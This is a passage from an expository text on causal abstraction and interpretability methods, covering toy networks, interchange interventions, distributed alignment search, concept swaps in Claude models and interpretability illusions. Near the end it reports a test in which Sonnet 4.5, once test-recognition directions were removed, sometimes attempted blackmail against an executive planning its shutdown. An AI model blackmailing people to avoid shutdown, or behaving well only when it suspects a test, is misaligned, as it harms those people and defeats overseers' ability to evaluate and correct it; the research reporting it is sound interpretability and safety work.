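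On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the final state. On the right, we translate the intervention first, apply it to the high-level model and run that model. Both routes must end in the same state. The translations may be partial, so some network states and interventions may have no translation. But the translations must cover every state and intervention of H, which rules out high-level values that correspond to nothing in the network.

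The left side of the equation is computed from the neurons alone. A feature in H therefore can't have an effect that the network lacks, so causal abstraction doesn't support the added-effects claim. It is relevant to the generalisation claim, because one high-level intervention can correspond to many low-level ones, and the equation has to hold for all of them.

Causal abstraction puts the feature and its carriers in separate models, which also removes Baumgartner's problem. That problem arose because he put both into one set of variables. An intervention on B₁ holds the other mechanisms of M fixed, and ω specifies which changes to neurons count as that intervention. This is close to a mathematical version of Woodward's answer.

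### Grouping neurons

Constructive abstraction is the special case of exact transformation that fits the ordinary idea of a feature carried by several neurons. We sort the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, and may leave some out. For each group, we choose a function that maps its activations to the value of the high-level variable. The groups and functions together form an alignment, which determines τ and ω. If H is an exact transformation of L under this τ and ω, then H is a constructive abstraction of L.

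Screening off follows from this definition. If two activation patterns in a group translate to the same feature value, setting the group to either one corresponds to the same high-level intervention. That intervention has only one result, so both runs must translate to it. Within a constructive abstraction, then, detail about the carriers beyond the feature value makes no difference to the high-level result. The downstream activations may still differ a little, as long as they translate to the same high-level values.

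In the made-up layer, let the variable F = 2h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ stand for the three neurons together. For the matched unit, a high-level model with output ReLU(F − 4) passes the test for every pattern. For the mismatched unit, no high-level model that computes the output from F alone can pass, because the two negative reviews both translate to F = 6 but get different outputs.

### The same-or-different network

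The example network has thirteen variables, which are four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. The first hidden layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

With inputs of 0 and 1, the sum u₁ + u₂ is 0 if the first pair is the same and 1 if it differs. The second hidden layer computes

v₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄), v₂ = ReLU(u₃ + u₄ − u₁ − u₂), v₃ = u₁ + u₂, v₄ = u₃ + u₄,

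and the output is

y = ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 0.99v₃ − 0.99v₄).

An output of 0 means that the pairs are alike, and anything above 0 means that they aren't. Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a slip. With plus signs, two pairs that both differ would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly call them unlike. The output formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for a larger version of the network subtracts both terms. (For inputs of 0 and 1, weights of zero would do as well. The subtraction matters when one pair differs by more than the other, since v₁ + v₂ alone would then be above zero even though both pairs differ.)

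The alignment matches each Aᵢ with xᵢ. It matches B₁ with the group {u₁, u₂}, and B₁ is 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 if they aren't. It matches B₂ with {u₃, u₄} in the same way. C is 1 if y is at most 0. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in M.

| First pair | Second pair | u₁ + u₂ | u₃ + u₄ | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| differs | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
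| same | differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| differs | differs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table shows that M gets the network's answers right on ordinary runs, but a lookup table would do that too. The interventions test B₁. Take the input (1, 0, 1, 1), where the first pair differs and the second is the same. The first two hidden neurons have activations (1, 0), and y is 0.01. The input (0, 1, 1, 1) would have given (0, 1) instead. These two realisations of "the first pair differs" have no active neuron in common. If we overwrite (1, 0) with (0, 1) and let the network finish, y is still 0.01. If we overwrite it with (0, 0), the pattern for a pair that is the same, y drops to 0. M agrees with the network both times, since the swap leaves B₁ and C at 0, and the second change sets B₁ to 1, which makes C 1.

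One can check every case this way. For each of the 16 inputs, an experimenter can leave each of the two pairs of hidden neurons alone or set it to one of the three patterns that inputs produce, which makes 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. All of them fall under the four rows of the table, because the second hidden layer receives only the two sums from the first. The original version in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues has three possible shapes and more neurons. It allows 81³ = 531,441 combinations of one base input with two inputs to copy activations from, and they check the abstraction with code.

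Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also show that any alignment can be built by dropping some variables, merging others and then merging values. Here that means dropping the second hidden layer, then merging u₁ and u₂ into one variable, and finally merging (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one value. They connect merging values with Yablo's pigeon, because a model that kept (1, 0) and (0, 1) apart would suggest that the difference matters to the output.

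### Hidden values that no input produces

We can also set the first two hidden neurons to (1, 1), which no input does, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. The two activations are equal, so the alignment maps them to B₁ = 1, "the first pair is the same". M then gets the output wrong whether or not the second pair is the same. If it is, M predicts C = 1 (alike), but v₁ and v₃ are both 2, so the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means unlike. If the second pair differs, M predicts unlike, but the network outputs 0, which means alike.

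The fault is in the alignment's function for B₁. If B₁ is instead 1 only when u₁ + u₂ = 0, then (1, 1) translates to "the first pair differs" and M is right again in both cases. This function also matches the weights, since the next layer takes only the sum. But the two functions agree on every pattern that an input can produce, so an experimenter who only copies activations from one input to another cannot tell which is right.

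Even the better function fails for some neuron values. If the first two neurons are set to (100, 100) while the second pair differs, both pairs count as different, so M predicts alike, but the network outputs 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01. The network's arithmetic works only while neither pair of neurons has a sum more than 199 times the other's.

The official theory excludes such cases. When Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues build an alignment for experiments that copy activations between inputs, they leave the function undefined for any pattern that no input produces, so (1, 1) doesn't count against M. That's reasonable if the aim is to explain what the network does when it processes inputs, but it narrows what "M is true of the network" means. Adding a vector to the activations, as in steering, can easily put a network into states that no input produces, and an abstraction that holds for ordinary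 inputs may not hold there.

### Partial matches

Few trained networks will satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers measure how often it holds. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on one input (the base) but sets some of its variables to the values they take on another input (the source), and makes the matching change to the high-level model. IIA is the share of these interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's.

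The neuron u₁ alone doesn't carry B₁. Its activation is 0 for the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose members are equal, and also for (0, 1), whose members differ, so no function of u₁ can give the value of B₁. Yet if we copy only u₁ from source to base, the network gives the predicted answer in 11 of the 16 combinations of a base pair and a source pair, an IIA of 69%. Copying nothing would score 50%, and copying both neurons scores 100%. One of the 11 successes, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), puts the neurons into the state (1, 1), which no input produces, and gets the predicted answer by luck. A middling IIA can therefore mean that a researcher has found some of a feature's carriers and missed others.

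IIA is one of several ways to measure approximate abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction by a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic that summarizes the results. IIA measures only whether the outputs match and averages the results. Some earlier work used the worst case instead, which may be better for a safety claim because an average of 99% could hide a systematic failure on rare inputs. Any score also depends on which interventions the researcher samples.

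Approximation also matters to whether a network represents anything. Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it can misrepresent it. Suppose M fits a network except on one pair of different objects, which the network treats as the same. We'd like to say that the network misrepresents this pair. But a more complicated circuit with the exception built in fits the network perfectly. Under that circuit, the network makes no mistake; the circuit just has a variable with an odd definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that talk of misrepresentation depends on sometimes preferring a less accurate abstraction to a more accurate one. The equation alone gives no reason to prefer the simpler circuit, but they suggest that it may explain more, for instance because it predicts better.

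### Changing coordinates before grouping

In the example network, each feature has its own neurons by design. Training rarely produces this arrangement. A feature that is a direction in activation space shares its neurons with other features, but constructive abstraction requires groups of neurons that don't overlap.

We can fix this by describing the same activations in different coordinates before grouping them. A translation is a one-to-one function from the states of one set of variables to the states of another, so it loses no information and turns the original model into an equivalent one with new variables. H is an abstraction under translation of L if H is a constructive abstraction of L after some translation from a class we allow.

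Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate translation with a rotation. Two binary inputs feed two neurons, which hold the same two numbers turned by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂, y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

Neither neuron holds x₁ or x₂ alone. Rotating back gives two new coordinates that do, and a high-level model can use one variable for each. Setting the first coordinate to 1 without changing the second moves the neurons' activations from (0, 0) to (0.94, −0.34), but from (0.34, 0.94) to (1.28, 0.60). No fixed pair of values works for both, so this isn't a hard intervention on the neurons. The experimenter has to convert the network's activations to the new coordinates, change one coordinate and convert back.

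Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call an operation an "interventional" if it changes a mechanism in a way that may depend on the original mechanism. They permit only interventionals that behave like hard interventions in two ways. Two that target different variables have the same result in either order, and when two target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier one. Operations obtained from a translation always meet both conditions, so an experimenter can set one feature without undoing the setting of another.

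Translations also resolve an ambiguity that the recipe leaves in "set f to 9". A translation has to supply a full set of coordinates, so f needs two others, and these determine what stays fixed when f changes. If the other two are directions at right angles to w, setting f to 9 gives (5, 1, 1), which changes the mismatched unit's output. If they are h₁ and h₃, it gives (3, 9, 3), which doesn't. Both choices are linear and mathematically valid, so a claim that "this direction causes that output" is incomplete without specifying what the experimenter holds fixed.

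The extra freedom helps with trained networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that an earlier study of a network trained on the same-or-different task found no group of neurons that matched the circuit's intermediate variables, but did find a match after rotating a hidden layer. The study found the rotation with a training method called distributed alignment search.

### The circuit M*

A rotation seems an innocent change of description. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer a second circuit, M*, to show how much less innocent a translation can be. It has the same four inputs and gives the same answers, but computes them differently:

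- D₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
- D₂ = XNOR(XNOR(A₁, A₂), XNOR(A₃, A₄))
- C = D₂

D₂ computes the whole answer from the inputs in one step, and C copies it. D₁ records whether the first pair is the same, but nothing takes D₁ as input. No variable records whether the second pair is the same. Few people would say that a child who solved the task this way had compared two judgements about the pairs.

M is nevertheless an abstraction under translation of M*. The translation keeps the inputs and C, sets B₁ to D₁, and defines B₂ as XNOR(D₁, D₂). It is one-to-one because D₂ can be recovered as XNOR(B₁, B₂). On an ordinary run, B₂ equals XNOR(A₃, A₄), as in M.

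Setting B₁ in M corresponds to an odd intervention on M*. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), M* has D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0 and C = 0. In M, setting B₁ to 0 changes C to 1. In M*, setting D₁ to 0 doesn't change C, because D₁ isn't connected to anything. To count as setting B₁ to 0, the operation must also replace D₂'s mechanism with one that outputs 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ and 0 otherwise. Then D₂ becomes 1 and so does C, matching M. (Geiger, Harding and Icard label their worked example B₁ = 0, but it holds D₁ at 1 and has D₂ compute XNOR(A₃, A₄), which is the intervention for B₁ = 1.) If we have already fixed B₂, the operation must replace D₂ with a constant instead.

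On this input, then, changing B₁ in M* means flipping both D₁ and D₂, and only the flip of D₂ affects C. The dependence of C on B₁ is real in the sense that a definite operation produces it every time, but the experimenter builds most of that dependence into the operation. In the small network, the experimenter only has to overwrite u₁ and u₂, and the network's own weights produce the effect.

Geiger, Harding and Icard still accept that M* implements M. They argue that a purely interventionist view gives no reason to object, because the translation lets us answer every question about what would happen if B₁ or B₂ had a different value, control the result completely, and control each variable separately. They think we hesitate because M is a poor explanation of M*, and they want to distinguish implementation from good explanation.

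That's consistent, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a much weaker statement than most readers would assume. It also weakens the link between abstraction and the generalisation claim, since a feature's apparent effects may come from the translation.

### Which changes of coordinates to allow

Once a researcher has fixed a high-level model, an alignment and a class of translations, anyone with the network's weights can test whether the model is true of the network by checking whether the equation holds for the interventions it covers. This improves on asking whether a feature is "really" a cause. The test rules out the label claim in cases like the small network, where one feature value predicts the result of swapping one set of active neurons for another. But the theory doesn't specify which translations to allow. A theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that if any translation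 is allowed, nearly any network that solves a task implements nearly any algorithm for it.

Researchers usually allow only linear changes of coordinates, such as rotations. This has some justification, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums and can easily use information that a weighted sum can recover. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has found a non-linear representation of a causal variable. Smaller networks do have such representations. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that a vector's direction stored which symbol it was, while its size stored the symbol's position. A rule that allowed only linear maps would miss this. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore don't require linearity in the theory, and treat each proposed set of features as a hypothesis that experiments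 can refute.

Requiring the change of coordinates to be linear doesn't exclude the trick in M* either. Suppose the output equals h₂, and h₁ is an idle neuron with no outgoing connections. Let the new coordinates be a = h₁ and b = h₂ − h₁. This change is linear and one-to-one, and the output is now a + b. Raising a while holding b fixed raises the output, even though a is the idle neuron's activation, because h₂ has to rise as well. A rotation doesn't allow this because its coordinates are at right angles, so when h₁ is one of them, changing it leaves h₂ unchanged.

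One could instead require a feature to act through the same neurons that determine its value. M* would fail this test, because the value of B₁ comes from D₁ but its effect goes through D₂. In the small network B₁ passes, since u₁ and u₂ determine its value and also carry its effect. This requirement seems close to what people have in mind when they object to M*, and it needs no theory of which properties are natural. It is incomplete because a direction can run partly through idle neurons and partly through working ones.

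Geiger, Harding and Icard doubt that one restriction on translations will suit every system. They expect the right class of translations to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. They want a good abstraction to predict cases beyond those used to find it. If a child who compares shapes and faces really uses M, she should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. A network's features should pass the same kind of test on new inputs.

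## Experiments that change a feature and watch the output

The features of the small same-or-different network were easy to test because its designers had decided which neurons would carry them. In a trained network, researchers usually start from a candidate direction. They change the activations along it during a run and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the feature's supposed meaning. They can add the direction, remove it, or set it to the value it has on another input.

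### Adding, removing and swapping a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, h ← h + αw, and the later layers then compute from the result. The experimenter chooses the strength α, the layer and the positions in the text. In the made-up layer, where w = (2, 1, −2), adding w once raises f by w·w = 9 for any text. Researchers also steer with directions for character traits, known as persona vectors.

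Ablation removes the feature by subtracting the component of h that lies along w, h ← h − (w·h / w·w)w. This sets f to 0 and changes nothing at right angles to w. But zero isn't always neutral. If f is usually about 50, setting it to 0 is a large decrease, so some experimenters set it to its average instead.

A swap is an interchange intervention on a direction. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records f. They then run it on a base input up to the same layer, move h along w until f equals the recorded value, and let the run finish. Unlike steering, which can use any strength, a swap gives the feature a value that the network produced on the source input.

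| Edit | h before | h after | f | Matched unit | Mismatched unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add w to the recipe | (3, 0, 3) | (5, 1, 1) | 0 → 9 | 0 → 5 | 3 → 9 |
| Remove w from the harsh review | (3, 0, 0) | (1.67, −0.67, 1.33) | 6 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 6 → 2 |
| Give the recipe the harsh review's f | (3, 0, 3) | (4.33, 0.67, 1.67) | 0 → 6 | 0 → 2 | 3 → 7 |

Both units respond to every edit, although only the matched unit's output is a function of f. Each edit changes all three carriers in the proportions 2 : 1 : −2, and the mismatched unit takes two of them as input. So a successful edit shows that the output depends on the activations along w. It can't show that the feature does anything independently of its carriers, because every edit changes them too (the point behind Baumgartner's objection). It also doesn't show whether another pattern with the same f would have had the same effect.

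A high-level causal model supplies specific predictions, which make the test harder to pass. The two negative reviews have f = 6 without any editing, and the mismatched unit outputs 6 for one and 3 for the other. After the swap, the recipe also has f = 6, but the mismatched unit outputs 7. The matched unit outputs 2 in all three cases. An experimenter who predicted only that the output would rise with f would count the mismatched unit as a success. Predicting a specific output from f would catch the error.

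### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turns the swap into a way to search for features. Earlier work on causal abstraction had assigned each high-level variable its own set of neurons and tried the possible assignments one by one. The paper's method, distributed alignment search (DAS), instead finds directions by gradient descent, which is also used to train the networks.

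Their small example is a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The high-level model has one variable for each input and combines them with a logical AND. To find out whether h₁ carries the first variable, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Giving the base the source's first value should make the answer true. But copying h₁ changes the hidden activations from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 0.94), which add up to 1.54, and the network answers "false".

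The swap works if we first rotate the layer by 20 degrees, so that its two coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Copying the first coordinate then turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating back gives the neurons the values (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

To calculate the IIA, we repeat this for all 16 combinations of base and source. Copying h₁ gives the predicted answer in 15 of them, an IIA of 94%, and copying the rotated coordinate gives it in all 16. An IIA is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. Here, the high-level model predicts "false" in 12 of the 16 cases, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%.

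In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose a layer of the network and the number of rotated coordinates, k, to give each high-level variable.
2. Start from some rotation matrix R.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both sets of activations by R.
4. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, multiply by the inverse of R to get back to neurons, and let the network finish.
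5. Compare the output with the high-level model's output after the matching swap, and adjust R to bring the two closer.
6. After many repetitions, count the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

If the high-level model has two variables, a single swap can take each one's coordinates from a different source. The network's weights stay frozen, so DAS can only choose which part of the activations to exchange. This still leaves enough freedom that researchers need separate controls to rule out subspaces that change the output by a route the network doesn't normally use.

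### Whole neurons and rotated coordinates

The main 2023 experiment used the same-or-different task, this time with trained networks. Each had three layers of 16 or 32 neurons and received four objects as lists of random numbers. The networks solved the task perfectly, even for objects that weren't in the training data. The high-level model had one variable for whether the first pair matched and another for whether the second did, like circuit M. Geiger, Wu and colleagues balanced the data between the two answers, so guessing scores 0.50. Their results for the first layer, with the rotated scores taken from the 16-neuron network, were:

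| What the swap exchanged | IIA |
|---|---|
| 8 rotated coordinates per variable | 1.00 |
| 2 rotated coordinates per variable | 0.97 |
| 1 rotated coordinate per variable | 0.88 |
| Whole neurons, chosen to be close to the best learned rotation | 0.73 |
| Whole neurons, best result of a direct search | 0.60 |

In the second layer no rotation scored above 0.67, and in the third the scores were near 0.50. This is probably because the network has already combined the two comparisons into an answer by then.

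The gap between 0.60 and 1.00 overstates how badly whole neurons do, because the direct search was weak. Of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, it tried only the 32 blocks of adjacent neurons, and the order of neurons in a layer like this is arbitrary. The search missed better choices, since whole neurons picked with the help of a rotation reached 0.73. The experiment doesn't establish the best score that whole neurons could get.

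The rotated scores are also biased upward, since they are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to learn the rotation. Overfitting probably explains little of the gap, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable numbers and DAS fitted them to 640,000 examples. The experiment is good evidence that a search for distributed features can find structure that a neuron-by-neuron search misses.

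A perfect score could still have come from a subspace that stored the objects rather than whether they matched. To check this, the researchers kept the first rotation fixed and learned a second one inside the subspace for the first pair. If half of that subspace had encoded the identity of the first object, swapping that half would have had the same effect as changing the object. The IIA was 0.51, no better than guessing, so the feature seems to encode whether the objects matched. Many of the swaps behind the perfect score replaced one matching pair with another, which should not change the answer. The score is therefore some evidence that differences between realisations didn't matter within the subspace.

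The same check had the opposite result in the second experiment, which used BERT, a 2018 Google language model, trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differ by one word. "He is in a taxi" implies "he is in a car", but "he is not in a taxi" doesn't imply "he is not in a car". The high-level model had one variable for whether the sentences contained a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence implied the one in the second. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, swapping 256 of the 768 rotated coordinates for each variable gave an IIA of 1.00, while the closest choice of whole neurons scored 0.51.

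But the researchers found that half of the subspace for the relation between the words carried the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.98. The apparent implication feature was a pair of stored words, which the network presumably compares later. Swapping the subspace always affected the answer as if the relation had been swapped, even though the layer didn't represent the relation. A perfect IIA can therefore show that a high-level variable predicts the output without showing that the network has already computed that variable.

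### Swapping concepts in Claude

The 2023 networks were small or trained for a single task. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, made swaps in Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic published the study in July 2026 and has released code for the method, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself without access to its activations.

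The researchers computed a direction at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary, instead of training a rotation for each task. For a given layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same and later positions, and averaged this over a thousand texts. They then multiplied the result by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores to get the directions. Adding the "spider" direction therefore makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it uses.

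Their swap exchanges two concepts within a single run. It expresses the part of h in the plane of the "spider" and "ant" directions as an amount of each, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves the part of h perpendicular to that plane unchanged. The experimenters usually repeat this at every position in the text and across a range of layers.

To complete a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to get from webs to a spider and from a spider to eight, but neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider". Replacing the "spider" feature with the "ant" feature changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, this kind of swap made the predicted new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

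To test whether the "ant" direction contains a bit of "6" and pushes the model directly towards that answer, the researchers swapped the answers' own directions, "8" for "6", at different depths. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that later layers still had to compute the answer.

An arithmetic example is even harder to explain as a push towards a particular word. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 goes through 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The experimenters inserted the same number both times, but the answer depended on which step it replaced. A variable in a computation should behave this way, so the label claim is hard to defend for these features.

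The researchers also replaced "France" with "China", which changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones for China. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps made the predicted answer the model's first choice. Country swaps succeeded 42 times out of 48, and number swaps never did. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's direction was only weakly active. The model may represent those concepts along directions that the lens doesn't find, or it may answer those questions some other way.

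A feature can also be active without affecting a particular output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and replaced the direction for each passage's language with the direction for another, for example "Spanish" with "French". When a question asked for the language or for a famous author who wrote in it, the answer changed to match the new language, but when the task was to continue the Spanish passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was about equally active in both tasks. A claim that a feature causes the output therefore needs to specify which output, as both Woodward and List and Menzies would expect.

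### Comparing edits of the same size

These directions were chosen for their average effect on the model's words, so it isn't surprising that changing them changes the model's reports. A fair test has to compare these changes with other edits, preferably of the same size, since any large enough disturbance will change the output.

The researchers therefore built a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. In one experiment, the model chose and named an item from a category, such as a sport, while the researchers swapped in a different item. With all edits scaled to the same size, the new item was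 among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials when they used the lens part, 5% when they used the remainder, and 88% when they used the plain lens directions.

The difference was smaller for questions with an unstated middle step. Across 90 prompts, swapping the lens part of a concept changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers repeated the remainder swap but held the related lens directions at their original values in the later layers, the rate fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect therefore came through the changes it caused along the lens directions in later layers.

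Both halves of such a vector carry information about the concept, so a researcher could label either one "China", but only the lens half has much direct effect on these answers. Being able to read a concept from a direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction. A comparison with the tuned lens, an older method trained to predict the model's next word from its intermediate activations, supports this. The tuned lens makes that prediction better than the Jacobian lens does, but on questions with a middle step, removing its directions changed the output about half as much as removing the Jacobian lens's directions.

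In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier relevant layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to answer "France" when asked for a different country. In the control, removing another country's direction by the same amount had a much smaller effect. The "France" direction seems to help the model avoid the word when asked to, even though it usually makes the word more likely.

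None of these controls compares a feature with single neurons of equal strength. The study's closest comparison measured how strongly the next block of the network responds to different directions. In the middle layers, the block responded about ten times as strongly to a lens direction as to a random one, and about as strongly to a single neuron's output as to a random direction. This suggests that lens directions have more influence downstream, but a large response in the next block may not change the answer. A direct comparison would edit the output of single neurons by the same amount and count how often the answer changed.

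### Activations the network never produces

Removing w from the harsh review left neuron 2 with an activation of −0.67. A ReLU neuron can't output a negative number, so no text could have put the layer into that state. The later units still compute an output from it, but training shaped their response only to activations of zero or more.

Similarly, in the network that computes AND, copying h₁ alone gave the state (0.60, 0.94), which none of the four inputs produces, and the network answered wrongly. Copying the rotated coordinate gave (0.60, 1.28), which is the state that the input (1, 1) produces. Working with whole neurons therefore made the network look less like the high-level model than it is. It can also make a network look more like the model than it is, because an impossible state can happen to produce the predicted answer.

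Swaps are safer than steering because each value comes from a real run, but the combination of values may still be new. If two features always rise and fall together, giving one of them a value from another text can create a pairing the network has never handled. Nobody can check for this by listing all the possible states of a large model, but experimenters can look for signs of damage. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing more lens directions, or removing them in later layers, tended to make the model's descriptions of its own experience incoherent. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before the content of its descriptions changed.

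Researchers put Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. In 180 unedited runs, the model mentioned being tested 71% of the time and never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it mentioned being tested in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognising the test was one cause of its good behaviour.

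That is the most natural reading, especially as the model's reasoning stayed coherent and treated the shutdown as real. But the edited runs were compared with unedited ones. Removing 28 directions at every position and across many layers is a large edit, and it might have made the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Removing 28 unrelated directions by the same amount would help settle this. If the model still never attempted blackmail after that edit, it would be much more convincing that recognizing the test had prevented blackmail in the unedited runs.

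## Control experiments and false positives

The blackmail experiment needed a comparison with an unrelated edit of the same size. Distributed alignment search (DAS) needs controls even more, because it adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it changes the output in the predicted way. It can reach a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) by finding the feature or by finding some other way to change the output.

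### Swaps through an inactive pathway

A small network that Makelov, Lange and Nanda built for *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how a swap can succeed along the wrong direction. It has one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies its input x to its output through neuron h₃. Neuron h₁ also holds x but is not connected to the output. Neuron h₂ is connected to the output, but its activation is always 0.

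With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping the direction (1, 1, 0), which measures h₁ + h₂, gives the same output. The sum is 1 for the base and 5 for the source, so the swap adds 2 to each of the two neurons and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although h₃ still has its old value. The swap gets its information about the source from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and changes the output through h₂, which carries no information about the source because it is 0 for both inputs.

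Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they found a case of it in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a store and John gives something to the other person. The right answer is the name that occurs only once, here Mary. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this information to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 (a hidden layer of the transformer) lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing to the task.

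Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in that block anyway, and in the residual stream just after it. They measured the model's preference as the difference between the scores it gives the two names. A swap that removes more than 100% of the preference usually makes the model choose the wrong name.

| What the swap exchanged | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
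| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the weights after it cancel out. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 weighted sums of them, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions do not affect later computation. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP layer but little of it in the residual stream.

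The whole-layer swaps are at least as informative. If the position signal normally passed through the MLP layer, swapping the entire layer would have swapped the signal too. The whole-layer swap didn't do this, yet swapping one direction within the layer removed almost half of the model's preference. Both kinds of swap worked in the residual stream.

The small network's output, 2h₂ + h₃, can also be written as (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃, which on an ordinary run is x − x + x. On this description, h₁ + h₂ does carry x to the output, but h₁ − h₂ normally cancels it, and the swap disrupts the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary for their small network. They find this second description implausible for language models, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain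 such a cancelling pair.

The same mechanism may explain why fact editing works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, as Hase and colleagues had found. In fact editing, researchers slightly change a weight matrix so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so an edit can also succeed by activating an inactive pathway. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer.

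### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, the cases Makelov et al. call illusions are facts about distributed representations that a good method should find.

They begin with the small network, where they argue that removing the disconnected part would also discredit h₃, the neuron that really does the copying. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. They calculate that a swap along the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But this calculation uses a shortened vector, and a swap along a direction requires rescaling the vector to length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5. (A footnote in the reply claims that rescaling would make the discrepancy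 larger, which is a mistake.)

The check is still useless in this network, for a different reason. The output depends on a single weighted sum of the hidden neurons, so only one direction is fully connected to it. Removing the disconnected part of any direction that affects the output leaves only this connected direction, so the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes. The check can tell directions apart only in networks where many directions affect later computation, as in GPT-2. But Wu and colleagues are right that a genuine feature can have a disconnected part, because activations also vary along dimensions that later weights cancel. The relevant measure is how much of the effect disappears when that part is removed.

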